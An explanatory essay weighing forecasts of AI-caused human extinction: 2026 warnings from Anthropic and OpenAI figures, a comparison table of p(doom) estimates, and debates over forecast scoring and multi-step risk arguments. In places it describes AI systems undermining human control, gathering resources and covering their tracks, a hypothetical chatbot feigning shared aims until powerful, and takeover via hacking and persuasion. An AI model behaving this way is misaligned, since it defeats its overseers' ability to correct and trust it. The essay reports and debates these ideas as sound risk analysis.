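# Are forecasts of human extinction from AI too gloomy? The critics' objections and the warnings from insiders

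## What do the extinction forecasts claim?

Some of the people who build and study artificial intelligence think it could kill everyone, and many of them put a probability on that. Such a figure is called p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI causes a catastrophe for humanity. Researchers have shared these numbers with each other for years and have occasionally issued joint public warnings. *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (Borel and Rothschild, 2024) reports that some 300 experts signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A resignation brought the subject to a mass audience in September 2026.

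### The statements of September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on the social network X that he had left Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had previously worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). He accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all mental work. *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (TheWrap, 2026) quotes the full thread, including his widely repeated claim that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

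Coxon was describing his colleagues' beliefs there, and he said "could" without giving a probability. International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* summarises his interviews with CNN and the Wall Street Journal. He told CNN that "right now there's no risk of extinction", because today's models cannot outsmart people to the degree required. He told the Wall Street Journal that by the end of 2027 things "could be out of control already", which leaves open whether anybody dies.

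Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed him. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Nobody else in this exchange put a number on extinction itself. His figure is a personal estimate and only a lower bound, so the probability he has in mind could be 11% or 50%. He added that the risk from present models is low. He worries about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. He conceded that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning such a system and is not clearly on track to find one.

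Samuel Marks leads Anthropic's research on scalable oversight, the supervision of systems whose work people can no longer check unaided. Writing in a personal capacity, he said that AI developers believe their technology "could cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", perhaps within the next few years. He gave no number. The words in brackets widen the claim, since an outcome as bad as extinction might still leave people alive. Marks also wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Exec Admits ‘We Do Not Yet Have A Plan’* reports his remark that current methods only "nudge" AI systems towards better behaviour.

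Paul Christiano co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training technique that helped make chatbots usable, and later ran safety at the US government's AI centre. On 9 September, as he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He does not use the word "extinction". He expects humanity to permanently lose control of superintelligence if developers build it without more robust alignment, and adds: "If that happens then most people could die." The death of most people is thus a possible outcome that depends on two conditions, inadequate alignment and loss of control. In a footnote he put the risk at 4% over one year and 15% over three, and described these numbers as a way of stating subjective beliefs. Semafor's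 headline, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), nevertheless presented him as supporting a warning of extinction, and the item quoted "Most people could die" without the words "If that happens".

Christiano's views changed a good deal that autumn. On a podcast of 16 November he said the risk of an AI takeover within the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Constantin, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, 2026). He was alarmed about speed because of how well AI systems had begun to do at research in mathematics and computer science, and because of data suggesting that the pace of AI progress had roughly doubled within a year (quoted in thezvi, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, 2026). He has also compared the odds to a coin flip, but only if developers build AI as fast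 and as easily as they can (lectures in Christiano and Wiblin, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026). He hopes the real probability is much lower because they will not.

### Possible, fairly likely or nearly certain

The argument that followed these statements ran together three claims that need quite different evidence.

Coxon and Marks said that extinction is possible, as did the signatories of 2023. Someone can believe this whether they put the odds at one in three or one in a million, so accepting it doesn't settle how worried to be.

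Hubinger said that the chance is substantial, and other prominent figures agree. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies the field, at 10 to 20% for extinction; Elon Musk at up to 20%; and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, at 25% for things going "really, really badly". Someone who says 10% thinks survival is nine times as likely as extinction. Axios suggests that inside a laboratory, a figure of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. Outsiders hear it as they would hear a 10% chance of a plane crash, which would be enough to keep them from boarding.

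Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the oldest organisation in AI safety, make a much stronger claim. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, every human will die. Scott Alexander, who reviewed the book on his blog Astral Codex Ten, describes its central comparison, which is between evolution and AI training. Evolution selected our ancestors only for passing on their genes, but it produced creatures with many different drives, who now use contraception and join monasteries. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to work the same way, so that developers reward a target and get a system whose wants are only loosely and unpredictably related to it.

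Yudkowsky and Soares imagine Mink, a chatbot that a company trains to keep users engaged. Mink might come to prefer artificial chat partners to human ones, or strings of gibberish that set off its engagement detector more strongly than any conversation does. While Mink is weak, it says it wants good chats with people, because that keeps the company happy. Once it is superintelligent, it pursues what it actually wants, which doesn't include people. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that governments should ban research that makes AI more capable. Alexander reads their odds of human extinction as 95 to 99%, though he finds them cagey about it. His own p(doom) is below 25%.

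A critic can refute the claim that extinction is nearly certain by describing one plausible way for things to go well. That doesn't refute Hubinger's estimate, which already allows up to a 90% chance that somebody survives the decade. To lower his estimate of the risk to 1%, the critic has to show that disaster is very unlikely, which is much harder. Strong and weak claims can also be confused when the evidence points toward danger. An incident in which an AI system breaks out of a test is some evidence that loss of control can happen, but it is far from proving that superintelligence kills everyone.

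The book's thesis is also conditional, so it is closer to the middling estimates than it sounds. A reader could accept it completely but see only a 30% chance that anyone builds superintelligence in the next ten years. That reader's p(doom) for the decade, from this cause, would be at most about 30%.

### The argument in four steps

One line of reasoning underlies all three claims:

1. AI becomes far more capable than people.
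2. Its aims differ from ours.
3. It can overpower us.
4. We die as a result.

Christiano goes through the whole argument in his September statement. On capability, he cites OpenAI's prediction that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months; his own guess is several months to several years. He thinks the field could then make more algorithmic progress in six months than in the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and that superintelligence would follow. He calls the existing evidence for this feedback loop very uncertain. On aims, he points to reinforcement learning, in which developers train AI agents to collect as much reward as they can. He argues that an agent trained this way may find reasons to undermine human control, gather resources and cover its tracks, and he takes recent incidents as a sign that the danger is more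 than theoretical.

In his November lectures, he explains how AI systems could overpower humanity through the advantages he expects them to have in hacking, persuasion, robotics and new weapons. By a takeover he means that AI systems would control what happens on Earth as humans do now, and that anyone who tried to stop them would have as little chance as one person fighting the US military. He is least definite about death. He thinks it "reasonably likely" that many people would die in the transition, or soon afterwards if humanity could not keep its environment habitable, but he does not say that everyone would.

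Forecasters who stop at the point in this chain where AI overpowers humanity are predicting disempowerment, meaning that humanity permanently loses control of its future, whether or not people survive. Those who follow the chain to its end are predicting extinction, the death of every human being. Existential catastrophe is a wider term that covers extinction, disempowerment and any other permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes these outcomes from catastrophic risks, which may affect around a tenth of the world's population but leave room for recovery.

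A forecaster's estimate can vary widely depending on the term used. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former forecaster at OpenAI, told Borel that he would put perhaps 20% on AI killing everyone and 70% on "some sort of catastrophe". A blogger later wrote about a 70% estimate of Kokotajlo's for catastrophe, but the headline presented it as the odds of human extinction (gcoleman86).

Most critics attack one particular step:

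- **Capability.** Some researchers put the risk at effectively zero because they think the field is not on course for the leap in question, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and veteran critic of AI companies, faulted Coxon mainly on timing, and otherwise called his account of the laboratories plausible, according to Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*.
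- **Aims.** Other critics grant the powerful AI and deny the mismatch. Training, they say, yields systems close enough to what their makers want, and engineers will correct the faults as they turn up.
- **Overpowering.** Intelligence does not by itself confer command of armies, factories and power grids, and people would resist.
- **Death.** Killing every last person is far harder than killing a great many, and an AI system in charge might have no reason to do it. Marcus's complaint that the forecasters know very little about the fields from which the disaster would come bears on this step and on the overpowering.

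Two of the most common objections are that a probability for an unprecedented event means nothing and that the warnings are marketing. Neither is about any step in the argument, so both could be correct and the argument could still be sound.

The argument needs all four steps, so its probability is the product of four probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps hold. If each step has a probability of 56%, the total is about 10%. At 71% a step, it is about 25%. A total of 95% requires nearly 99% at each step. Hubinger's minimum therefore requires only slightly better than even odds at each step, while Yudkowsky and Soares must be nearly certain of every step.

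Alexander thinks the reasonable reply to the case for danger is to multiply probabilities in this way, since with enough uncertain delays chained together, the danger point may be a century away. He answers that it is hard to pick probabilities that leave less than a 5 to 10% chance of the full disaster within a decade. That seems too quick, because someone who gives each step 20% ends at 0.16%, and he does not show that 20% is unreasonable. But low probabilities for every step are harder to defend than they look, because the steps depend on one another. If AI has become vastly more capable than people and has different goals, 20% is a rather low probability that it could overpower them.

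The chain also leaves out two kinds of risk that Grey and Segerie list: misuse, where people use AI to do harm, and systemic risks, where humans gradually lose control with no single system at fault. For example, a group could design a pandemic with the help of an obedient AI, without any misaligned superintelligence. People differ on whether they include such routes in their p(doom), and they seldom say whether they do.

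### Whose number, for what, by when

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and was for years chief AI scientist at Meta, is at the low end. Published lists of these estimates put his below 0.01%, less likely than an asteroid wiping us out. At the other end, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that he put the chance at 99.9% within a hundred years.

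| Who | Estimate | Event | Period | Date | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | below 0.01% | extinction | none given | by 2024 | published lists |
| Christiano | 4%; 15% | irreversible loss of control | 1 year; 3 years | Sept 2026 | Christiano |
| Christiano | nearer 10% than 1% | AI takeover | 1 year | Nov 2026 | Constantin |
| Hubinger | above 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years | Sept 2026 | TheWrap |
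| Hinton | 10–20% | extinction | none given | before Sept 2026 | Axios |
| Musk | up to 20% | "the risk" | none given | undated | Axios |
| Kokotajlo | 20%; 70% | AI kills everyone; some catastrophe | none given | Nov 2024 | Borel and Rothschild |
| Alexander | below 25% | "p(doom)", undefined | none given | 2025 | Astral Codex Ten |
| Amodei | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none given | 2025 | Axios |
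| Yudkowsky and Soares | 95–99%, on Alexander's reading | AI wipes out humanity | none given | 2025 | Astral Codex Ten |
| Yampolskiy | 99.9% | extinction | 100 years | 2024 | Fridman's podcast |

For most pairs of these people, the figures don't show who is gloomier. Amodei's 25% looks worse than Hubinger's 10%, but it is the chance of things going really, really badly, which can happen without killing everyone. Kokotajlo's two answers differ by a factor of three and a half only because they are about different events. Hubinger's figure is also a minimum, whereas Musk and Alexander gave maximums.

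Differences in time period distort the comparison just as much. A constant risk that adds up to 10% over ten years adds up to about 65% over a hundred, so part of the gap between Hubinger's and Yampolskiy's forecasts comes from the different periods they cover. The real risk is unlikely to stay constant, and Christiano's September figures imply that it grows, since 4% a year would add up to about 11.5% over three years and he said 15%. It is impossible to tell whether he was gloomier than Hubinger that month, because that depends on how often loss of control ends in everyone's death and on what each man expects after the third year. Most of the other forecasters gave no period.

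The dates matter because people change their minds. Christiano's one-year figure rose by a factor of roughly two or more in under ten weeks, so a number from 2024 may no longer be what the forecaster believes.

Critics blur these distinctions as readily as believers do. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, an essay against the whole practice, Shendruk (2026) defines p(doom) as the probability of extinction alone. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly, but a few lines later has him predicting doom "by 2030", about six years earlier than he forecast.

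Still, careful definitions will not resolve the disagreement. LeCun and Hinton both estimate the probability of extinction with no deadline, and Hinton's figure is at least a thousand times LeCun's.

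## Do the probabilities mean anything?

In his newsletter Big Technology, the technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz responded to the September warnings by calling the risk of human extinction from AI completely unquantifiable. He wrote that employees of AI companies are guessing at what might happen after years of further development, and that a percentage only makes the guess look like mathematics. On this view, nobody has the information to tell 10% from 0.01%, so Hubinger's figure is evidence of little except what Hubinger believes. Someone can hold this view without thinking the risk is small.

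### The case against the numbers

Two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), make the fullest case of this kind in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They object to governments acting on forecasts of extinction, though not to academics making them or companies using them privately, because a government that restricts people's freedom owes those people a reason, and a probability alone doesn't provide one. If somebody announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, we would ask for evidence. A forecaster can try to satisfy a sceptic with past cases, a theory or a personal track record, but they argue that all of these fail for extinction from AI.

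Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. The choice of class might move the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Political events are harder to estimate this way. Philip Tetlock, who has spent decades studying forecasters, points out that a Greek exit from the euro looked unique in 2015, but one could still group it with failed negotiations or withdrawals from treaties. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction from AI is far more unusual than that. People have compared it with the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these comparisons helps much in estimating whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

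With a good theory, scientists can estimate the odds of something that has never happened. They can do this for human extinction by asteroid because thousands of small impacts show how frequency falls with size, and data from nuclear tests help them work out how much dust would ruin agriculture worldwide. There is no comparable pattern for AI. Some researchers predict when AI will match people by estimating how much computation a human brain performs, but those assumptions are much shakier than the asteroid ones and don't help estimate the chance of losing control of AI. The academic literature doesn't provide a firmer basis either. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found bold, often unsubstantiated claims and speculative calculations.

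That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor consider the best exercise of its kind, the AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 was about eight times that of the superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the forecasts are too high, because people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting, and a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment within the AI safety community. They deliberately omit reasons why forecasts might be too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions. That may be a fair rule for deciding who must justify a law, but it can't establish that the real risk is lower than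 the forecasts, which would require looking at biases in both directions.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects on scientific grounds. She told CNN, in a story that Scripps News carried, that scientific claims must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation could prove them wrong. Otherwise, she said, they resemble religious arguments. Hubinger's forecast does badly on this test. If everyone is alive in 2036, that may well be the outcome he thought more likely, and if everyone is dead, nobody will be able to confirm the forecast. A strict falsifiability requirement would also rule out LeCun's more optimistic figure, since only extinction could count against it.

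Khlaaf's objection applies more strongly to a reply Soares gave in the same story. When CNN asked how AI would kill everyone, he treated the details as unimportant because, in his view, an AI that kept improving itself would think of methods that people cannot. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, called this sort of reasoning "handwaving" and wants measurable evidence before anyone legislates. A novice can be sure of losing to a chess champion without knowing which moves the champion will play, because champions have beaten so many novices. No superintelligence has such a record, so Soares has to argue for its powers from first principles, and a reader who doubts that argument has nothing to check it against.

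### How forecasters get scored

Forecasters who can't show their reasoning might still earn trust through their results. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. But calibration alone doesn't make forecasts very useful. In a town where it rains on half of all days, someone who forecasts a 50% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet.

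The Brier score measures how calibrated and informative a person's forecasts are. Each forecast is a number between 0 and 1, and each outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome across all the questions. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

Suppose Ana and Ben each forecast ten events, and eight happen. Ana gives every event an 80% chance. Her penalty is 0.04 on each of the eight and 0.64 on each of the other two, for an average of 0.16. Ben gives every event a 99% chance. His penalty is almost nothing on the eight but 0.98 on each of the other two, for an average of about 0.20. Both leaned the right way on eight events, but Ben's overconfidence gave him the worse score.

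Ana and Ben also forecast whether humanity will go extinct this year. Ana says 1%, Ben says one in a million, and humanity survives. Ana's penalty is 0.0001 and Ben's is practically zero. If Ben is right about the odds, Ana's forecast was 10,000 times too high, but her penalty is tiny. On an ordinary question where she said 71%, he said 70% and the event happened, she would gain 59 times as much on him as she lost on the extinction question. Ana can therefore have the better overall record while being badly wrong about extinction.

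Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point with two imaginary forecasters. F always knows and reports the true probability of an event. G does too, but never reports a probability below 1%. F is better by construction, yet Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of getting a better Brier score than G. It would take about a hundred million with the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened.

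The number of questions needed under the Brier score is as high as a trillion largely because F and G answer different questions, so luck in the questions has a much larger effect than the small difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and about a hundred thousand would be enough under either rule. That is still far more than anybody answers in a lifetime, and the questions would have to include many hundreds of rare events with known outcomes. So the conclusion still holds, though the number needed is ten million times smaller.

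Narayanan and Kapoor also see a problem in how scoring treats uncertainty. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who put zero on something that happens, so it makes sense to err upwards. A forecaster who is torn between several values also does best to report their average. If one in a million, 0.1% and 15% seem equally plausible, the average is about 5%, but they think the middle value, 0.1%, may be closer to what we mean by a person's true belief. Bates similarly argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay written for a prize competition, that averages mislead when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. He puts the best estimate of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, and thinks it more likely than not that the true risk is below 3%. This is a good reason to publish the whole spread, but not to act on the middle value, because somebody who had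 to bet on the outcome would want odds based on the 5%.

A good record on one-year questions doesn't show that a forecast about 2100 is reliable either. Forecasters can judge next year's election largely from things that already exist, such as the candidates, the polls and the state of the economy, and they soon find out whether they were right. Extinction by 2100 depends partly on machines and institutions that nobody has seen, and no forecaster has ever had feedback on a question like it. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that a superb record on elections wouldn't make us believe a forecaster who announced that aliens would land within a year.

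Reciprocal scoring is meant to avoid the wait for an outcome by rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. On some questions, such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, its forecasts have been as good as those from the ordinary method. But it assumes that people who work harder on a question get closer to the truth, and that they have no better way to guess what the others will say. For extinction from AI, there may be little evidence to work on, and forecasters can copy the published medians of earlier exercises.

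### Deciding without a number

Joseph Carlsmith shares some of this scepticism about distant forecasts. But in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a long report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, he points out that people who care about the future and can influence it make bets on it whether they state forecasts or not. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would certainly prevent a disaster that costs $100 billion. A government that turns it down as poor value is acting as if the disaster had less than a 1% chance of happening, even if it never states a number.

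Critics of the numbers also judge how likely extinction is. Kantrowitz says it would be unwise to dismiss the fears completely, which makes sense only if the chance isn't negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They say this is about a thousand times too high for a techno-optimist, which would put a techno-optimist's maximum near 0.015%.

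The two have an answer to the point about implicit bets. They want governments to adopt policies that help across a range of possible risks and do no harm if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay at AI Snake Oil, asked how they could know this if the forecasts are so unreliable. He also asked whether the uncertainty applied in both directions, so that the policies should also work if the risk is high. Englander seems right, because nobody can be confident that a restriction raises the risk if nobody can estimate it.

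How much precision a government needs depends on the decision. If a measure is worth taking at any risk above 1%, it doesn't matter whether the risk is 5% or 20%, but whether it is 1% or 0.01% may determine the decision. With 8.3 billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 83 million expected deaths, while 0.01% amounts to 830,000. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that policymakers will do this calculation with an invented probability and conclude that they must halt AI development. Their fear is reasonable, since the expected death toll is no more reliable than the probability used to calculate it.

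A different reader of their essay noticed another problem with using p(doom) for policy. Suppose astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth, and everyone was sure that a space mission would deflect it. The probability of extinction would be close to zero, but it would be absurd to cancel the mission for that reason. Likewise, people may give a low p(doom) because they assume that companies and governments will take strong precautions. Policymakers need to know how much a particular precaution would change the risk, and hardly any of the famous numbers show that.

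The other main reply concerns testing. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman, a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, defends putting probabilities on rare and distant events, partly for the sake of accountability, because stated probabilities let others track who predicts AI progress accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor agree about milestones of progress, since a forecaster who has been right about when AI would reach earlier milestones deserves some trust about the next ones.

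They warn that the questions may not measure what they seem to. They cite a Metaculus question on which more than 1,300 forecasters, at the time of writing, gave a combined 96% probability to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They accept the 96% on that definition but think it means little, since exam results don't even show whether AI will replace workers. They would rather see forecasts of labour-market effects or of military spending on AI. Questions like these can show who understands the pace of progress, but they are much less useful for judging whether a superintelligent AI would have any reason to kill people. A forecaster could get them all right and still be wrong about extinction.

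### Six premises that must all hold

Many forecasters who do show their working break the question into smaller ones. Carlsmith breaks it into six premises, each conditional on the ones before it. By 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks which confer power, such as research, strategy and persuasion, and that make plans with a good grasp of what gaining power would achieve.
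2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy these systems.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive to deploy anyway.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power, with damage on the order of $1 trillion or more.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered.
6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

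He multiplied his probabilities and got about a 5% chance of disempowerment, not extinction. He called the estimate highly unstable, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%.

A reader who gives each of the six premises a 60% probability ends up with a risk of 4.7%. At 80% each, the risk is 26%, and at 90% it is 53%. Most people would struggle to say whether they believe something at 60% or 80%, but across six premises that difference raises the risk more than fivefold.

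Rohin Shah, who edits the Alignment Newsletter, filled in his own numbers without looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he later revised to about 4%. He said the gap between their estimates was tiny compared with the overall uncertainty. Their agreement is mildly reassuring about the individual steps, but not about the choice of steps, which Shah took from the report.

Yudkowsky thinks arguments of this kind systematically produce estimates that are too low. His example in *Multiple stage fallacy* is an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at most a 50% chance at each stage, and so at most 2% overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages, and prediction markets put his chance of winning the nomination at 75%. A 50% chance at each of the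 two remaining stages would have given only 25%. One miss doesn't prove that the method is bad, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, but it illustrates how the method can go wrong.

According to a passage quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), the main error is to judge a later stage from today's point of view. A candidate who has come through the first four contests is stronger than he looked at the outset, so the forecaster has to imagine that he has come through them before estimating his chances in the fifth. Likewise, premise 5 in Carlsmith's list should look more probable if AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage.

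People also avoid numbers near 0% or 100%, so splitting an argument into many steps can lower the final estimate. If a step with a 60% probability is split into two equally likely steps, each should get about 77%. A cautious reader who gives each one 60% lowers the combined estimate to 36% without any new evidence about AI. Some lists also treat a step as necessary when the outcome could happen without it. Carlsmith said he might add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit his premises.

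None of this makes it invalid to multiply probabilities. In *The multiple stage fallacy*, Yudkowsky says he has never used this style of reasoning and advises others against it. He singles out the blogger Jeff Kaufman's breakdown of the odds that cryonics works, meaning that future doctors can revive people frozen after death. Kaufman answered that all his probabilities were already conditional on the earlier steps. Carlsmith, in the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, took the worry seriously and added an appendix that recasts the argument with fewer premises. But he pointed out that someone who refuses to split a claim can easily overlook how many things must be true for it to hold. I think most forecasters would agree that this is the better argument, provided that the forecaster checks the product as well as the steps. A commenter on the same draft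 checked the 5% by noting that it implies 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which struck the commenter as an awful lot.

### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, ask how humanity might come through instead. They find four main ways:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific obstacles prevent AI from ever becoming extremely powerful.
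- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI arrives, but its goals keep it from destroying us.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

Doom requires all four to fail, since one success is enough to prevent it, so its probability is again a product of conditional probabilities. Doom here means extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts thousands of years, or a loss of autonomy so complete that people can no longer make meaningful choices. The time horizon is a few thousand years.

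| List | Probability given to each item | Resulting chance of doom |
|---|---|---|
| Six premises, all needed for doom | 0.6 | 4.7% |
| Six premises | 0.8 | 26% |
| Six premises | 0.9 | 53% |
| Four survival stories, any one enough | 0.2 | 41% |
| Four survival stories | 0.5 | 6% |
| Four survival stories | 0.9 | 0.01% |

Both halves of the table use the same arithmetic. A survival story with a 20% chance is equivalent to a premise of doom with an 80% chance, and four such premises multiply to a 41% chance of doom. The halves differ in the claims the reader has to believe. A cautious person who says "maybe" when asked whether AI systems will seek power and defeat us arrives at a low risk. The same person may be just as cautious about whether a worldwide ban will hold for millennia, or whether oversight will never fail, and will then arrive at a high risk.

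Cappelen and colleagues welcome this effect, because they want sceptics to defend a particular route to safety instead of picking holes in stories of disaster. Each route has its difficulties. Money and talent are pouring into AI, which counts against a technical plateau. A ban has to bind competitors who all want the benefits. AI systems and people may compete for resources, and small failures of oversight add up over the centuries. The strong optimist in the last row, who gives 90% to every story even after the earlier ones have failed, ends near the top of LeCun's range. A pessimist who gives 10% to each ends at 66%, which is 6,561 times as high. (The paper attaches this ratio to the chance of survival by a slip. Survival differs only by a factor of about three.)

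They conclude that the risk is at least 5%. If you are 80% sure that one of the plateaus will save us, extremely powerful AI still has a 20% chance of arriving, and to keep the risk of doom below 5% you must be more than 75% sure that alignment or oversight will work. They regard that as a strong commitment, but it doesn't seem very strong for someone who thinks engineers usually get dangerous technology under control. If that person were 95% sure that alignment or oversight would work, their estimate of the risk would fall to 1%.

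*Philosophy of AI*, the journal that published the paper, also published replies to it. In one of them, *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, Dung (2025) argues that if a list of survival stories leaves out a way to survive, its estimate of doom will be too high. He thinks the list does leave one out: a world with many superhuman AI systems, some or all of them misaligned, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. Adding a catch-all item for "anything else" wouldn't help, because nobody can put a probability on scenarios they haven't thought of. Arguments for doom, which are lists of premises, have the opposite weakness. They cover only some of the ways things could go wrong, so their estimates can be too low. Dung therefore treats survival lists as giving an upper limit on the risk and arguments for doom as giving a lower one, and recommends using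 both. If the lower limit were above the upper, at least one of the estimates would be wrong.

These limits help, but they only protect against forgotten scenarios. If the probabilities within a list are wrong, the "lower limit" can be too high and the "upper limit" too low. An optimist can also pad a survival list. Four stories at 20% each leave a 41% chance of doom, ten leave 11%, and adding more would lower it further.

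Cappelen and colleagues accepted a world of many AI systems as a fifth story. In a simple model, they find it safer than a world with a single dominant system. If each system has an even chance of being aligned, a single system gives humanity an even chance of survival. In a large population, about half the systems would be aligned, and that half could bargain for half the resources. That advantage disappears if the systems fight instead of bargaining, if the misaligned half can easily destroy us, or if making a system safe also makes it weaker.

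They also agreed that their method gives an upper limit in principle, which is awkward because their paper argues for a risk of at least 5%. They defend the method with an analogy. Suppose you invite a friend to a party and list the reasons he might not come, such as illness, a better party or trouble with the babysitter. Your list may be incomplete, but he is unlikely to stay away for a reason you haven't thought of. However, we have seen friends skip parties for years, and nobody has ever seen a civilisation survive superintelligence, so the missing reference class is a problem here again. Still, a forgotten story would have to be very likely to change the estimate much. If four stories at 50% each leave a 6% risk of doom, a fifth would need about an 84% chance of saving us, after all the others had failed, to bring the risk down to 1%.

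Other critics focused on individual stories. Rory Svarc defended alignment by noting that states have conflicting goals but mostly don't destroy each other. Cappelen and colleagues replied that states deter each other because their powers are roughly comparable, which may not be true of people and superintelligent machines. Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred suggested that mass unemployment could lead to a ban. Cappelen and colleagues replied that labour unrest has usually delayed automation rather than stopped it, with exceptions such as New Jersey's ban on self-service petrol.

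In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), Kate Vredenburgh noted that the survival stories paper reverses the usual starting point by having a decision-maker assume destruction and look for ways out. She also questioned its definition of doom, which leaves out a future in which people survive but live badly for a very long time. The reply was that different definitions suit different purposes. That is true, but it makes it harder to set upper and lower limits on the risk, as Dung plans to do. Carlsmith's figure is for permanent disempowerment by 2070, whereas the survival stories cover thousands of years and don't count a loss of political control alone as doom.

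## Will AI become powerful enough, and how soon?

AI could kill everyone within a decade only if it became far more capable than people well before the decade ended. Few sceptics say this is impossible, but they argue that it is likely to take longer because today's language models may be the wrong design, research may slow down as the easy discoveries run out, and society may take decades to put new AI to serious use. A long delay would lower a ten-year estimate like Hubinger's, but it would lower an estimate with no deadline only if people used the extra time to learn how to control the technology.

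### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, who oppose using extinction probabilities in policy, set out their view of the future in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count even technologies as important as electricity and the internet as normal. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as a tool that people control. They present this as the median outcome and don't give it a probability.

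"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes three stages: the invention of new methods, such as language models, the development of products that use them, and people's adoption of those products. Each stage has its own pace. Electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned whole factories around the production line and changed how they hired and organised workers.

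People adopt AI most slowly where its mistakes could do serious harm. Epic, which makes software for hospitals, built a tool to predict sepsis that did well in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve through practice and feedback, but this has taken over two decades because developers can't let cars learn by crashing repeatedly. Even where mistakes do little harm, people change their habits slowly. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only for between 0.5% and 3.5% of all working hours.

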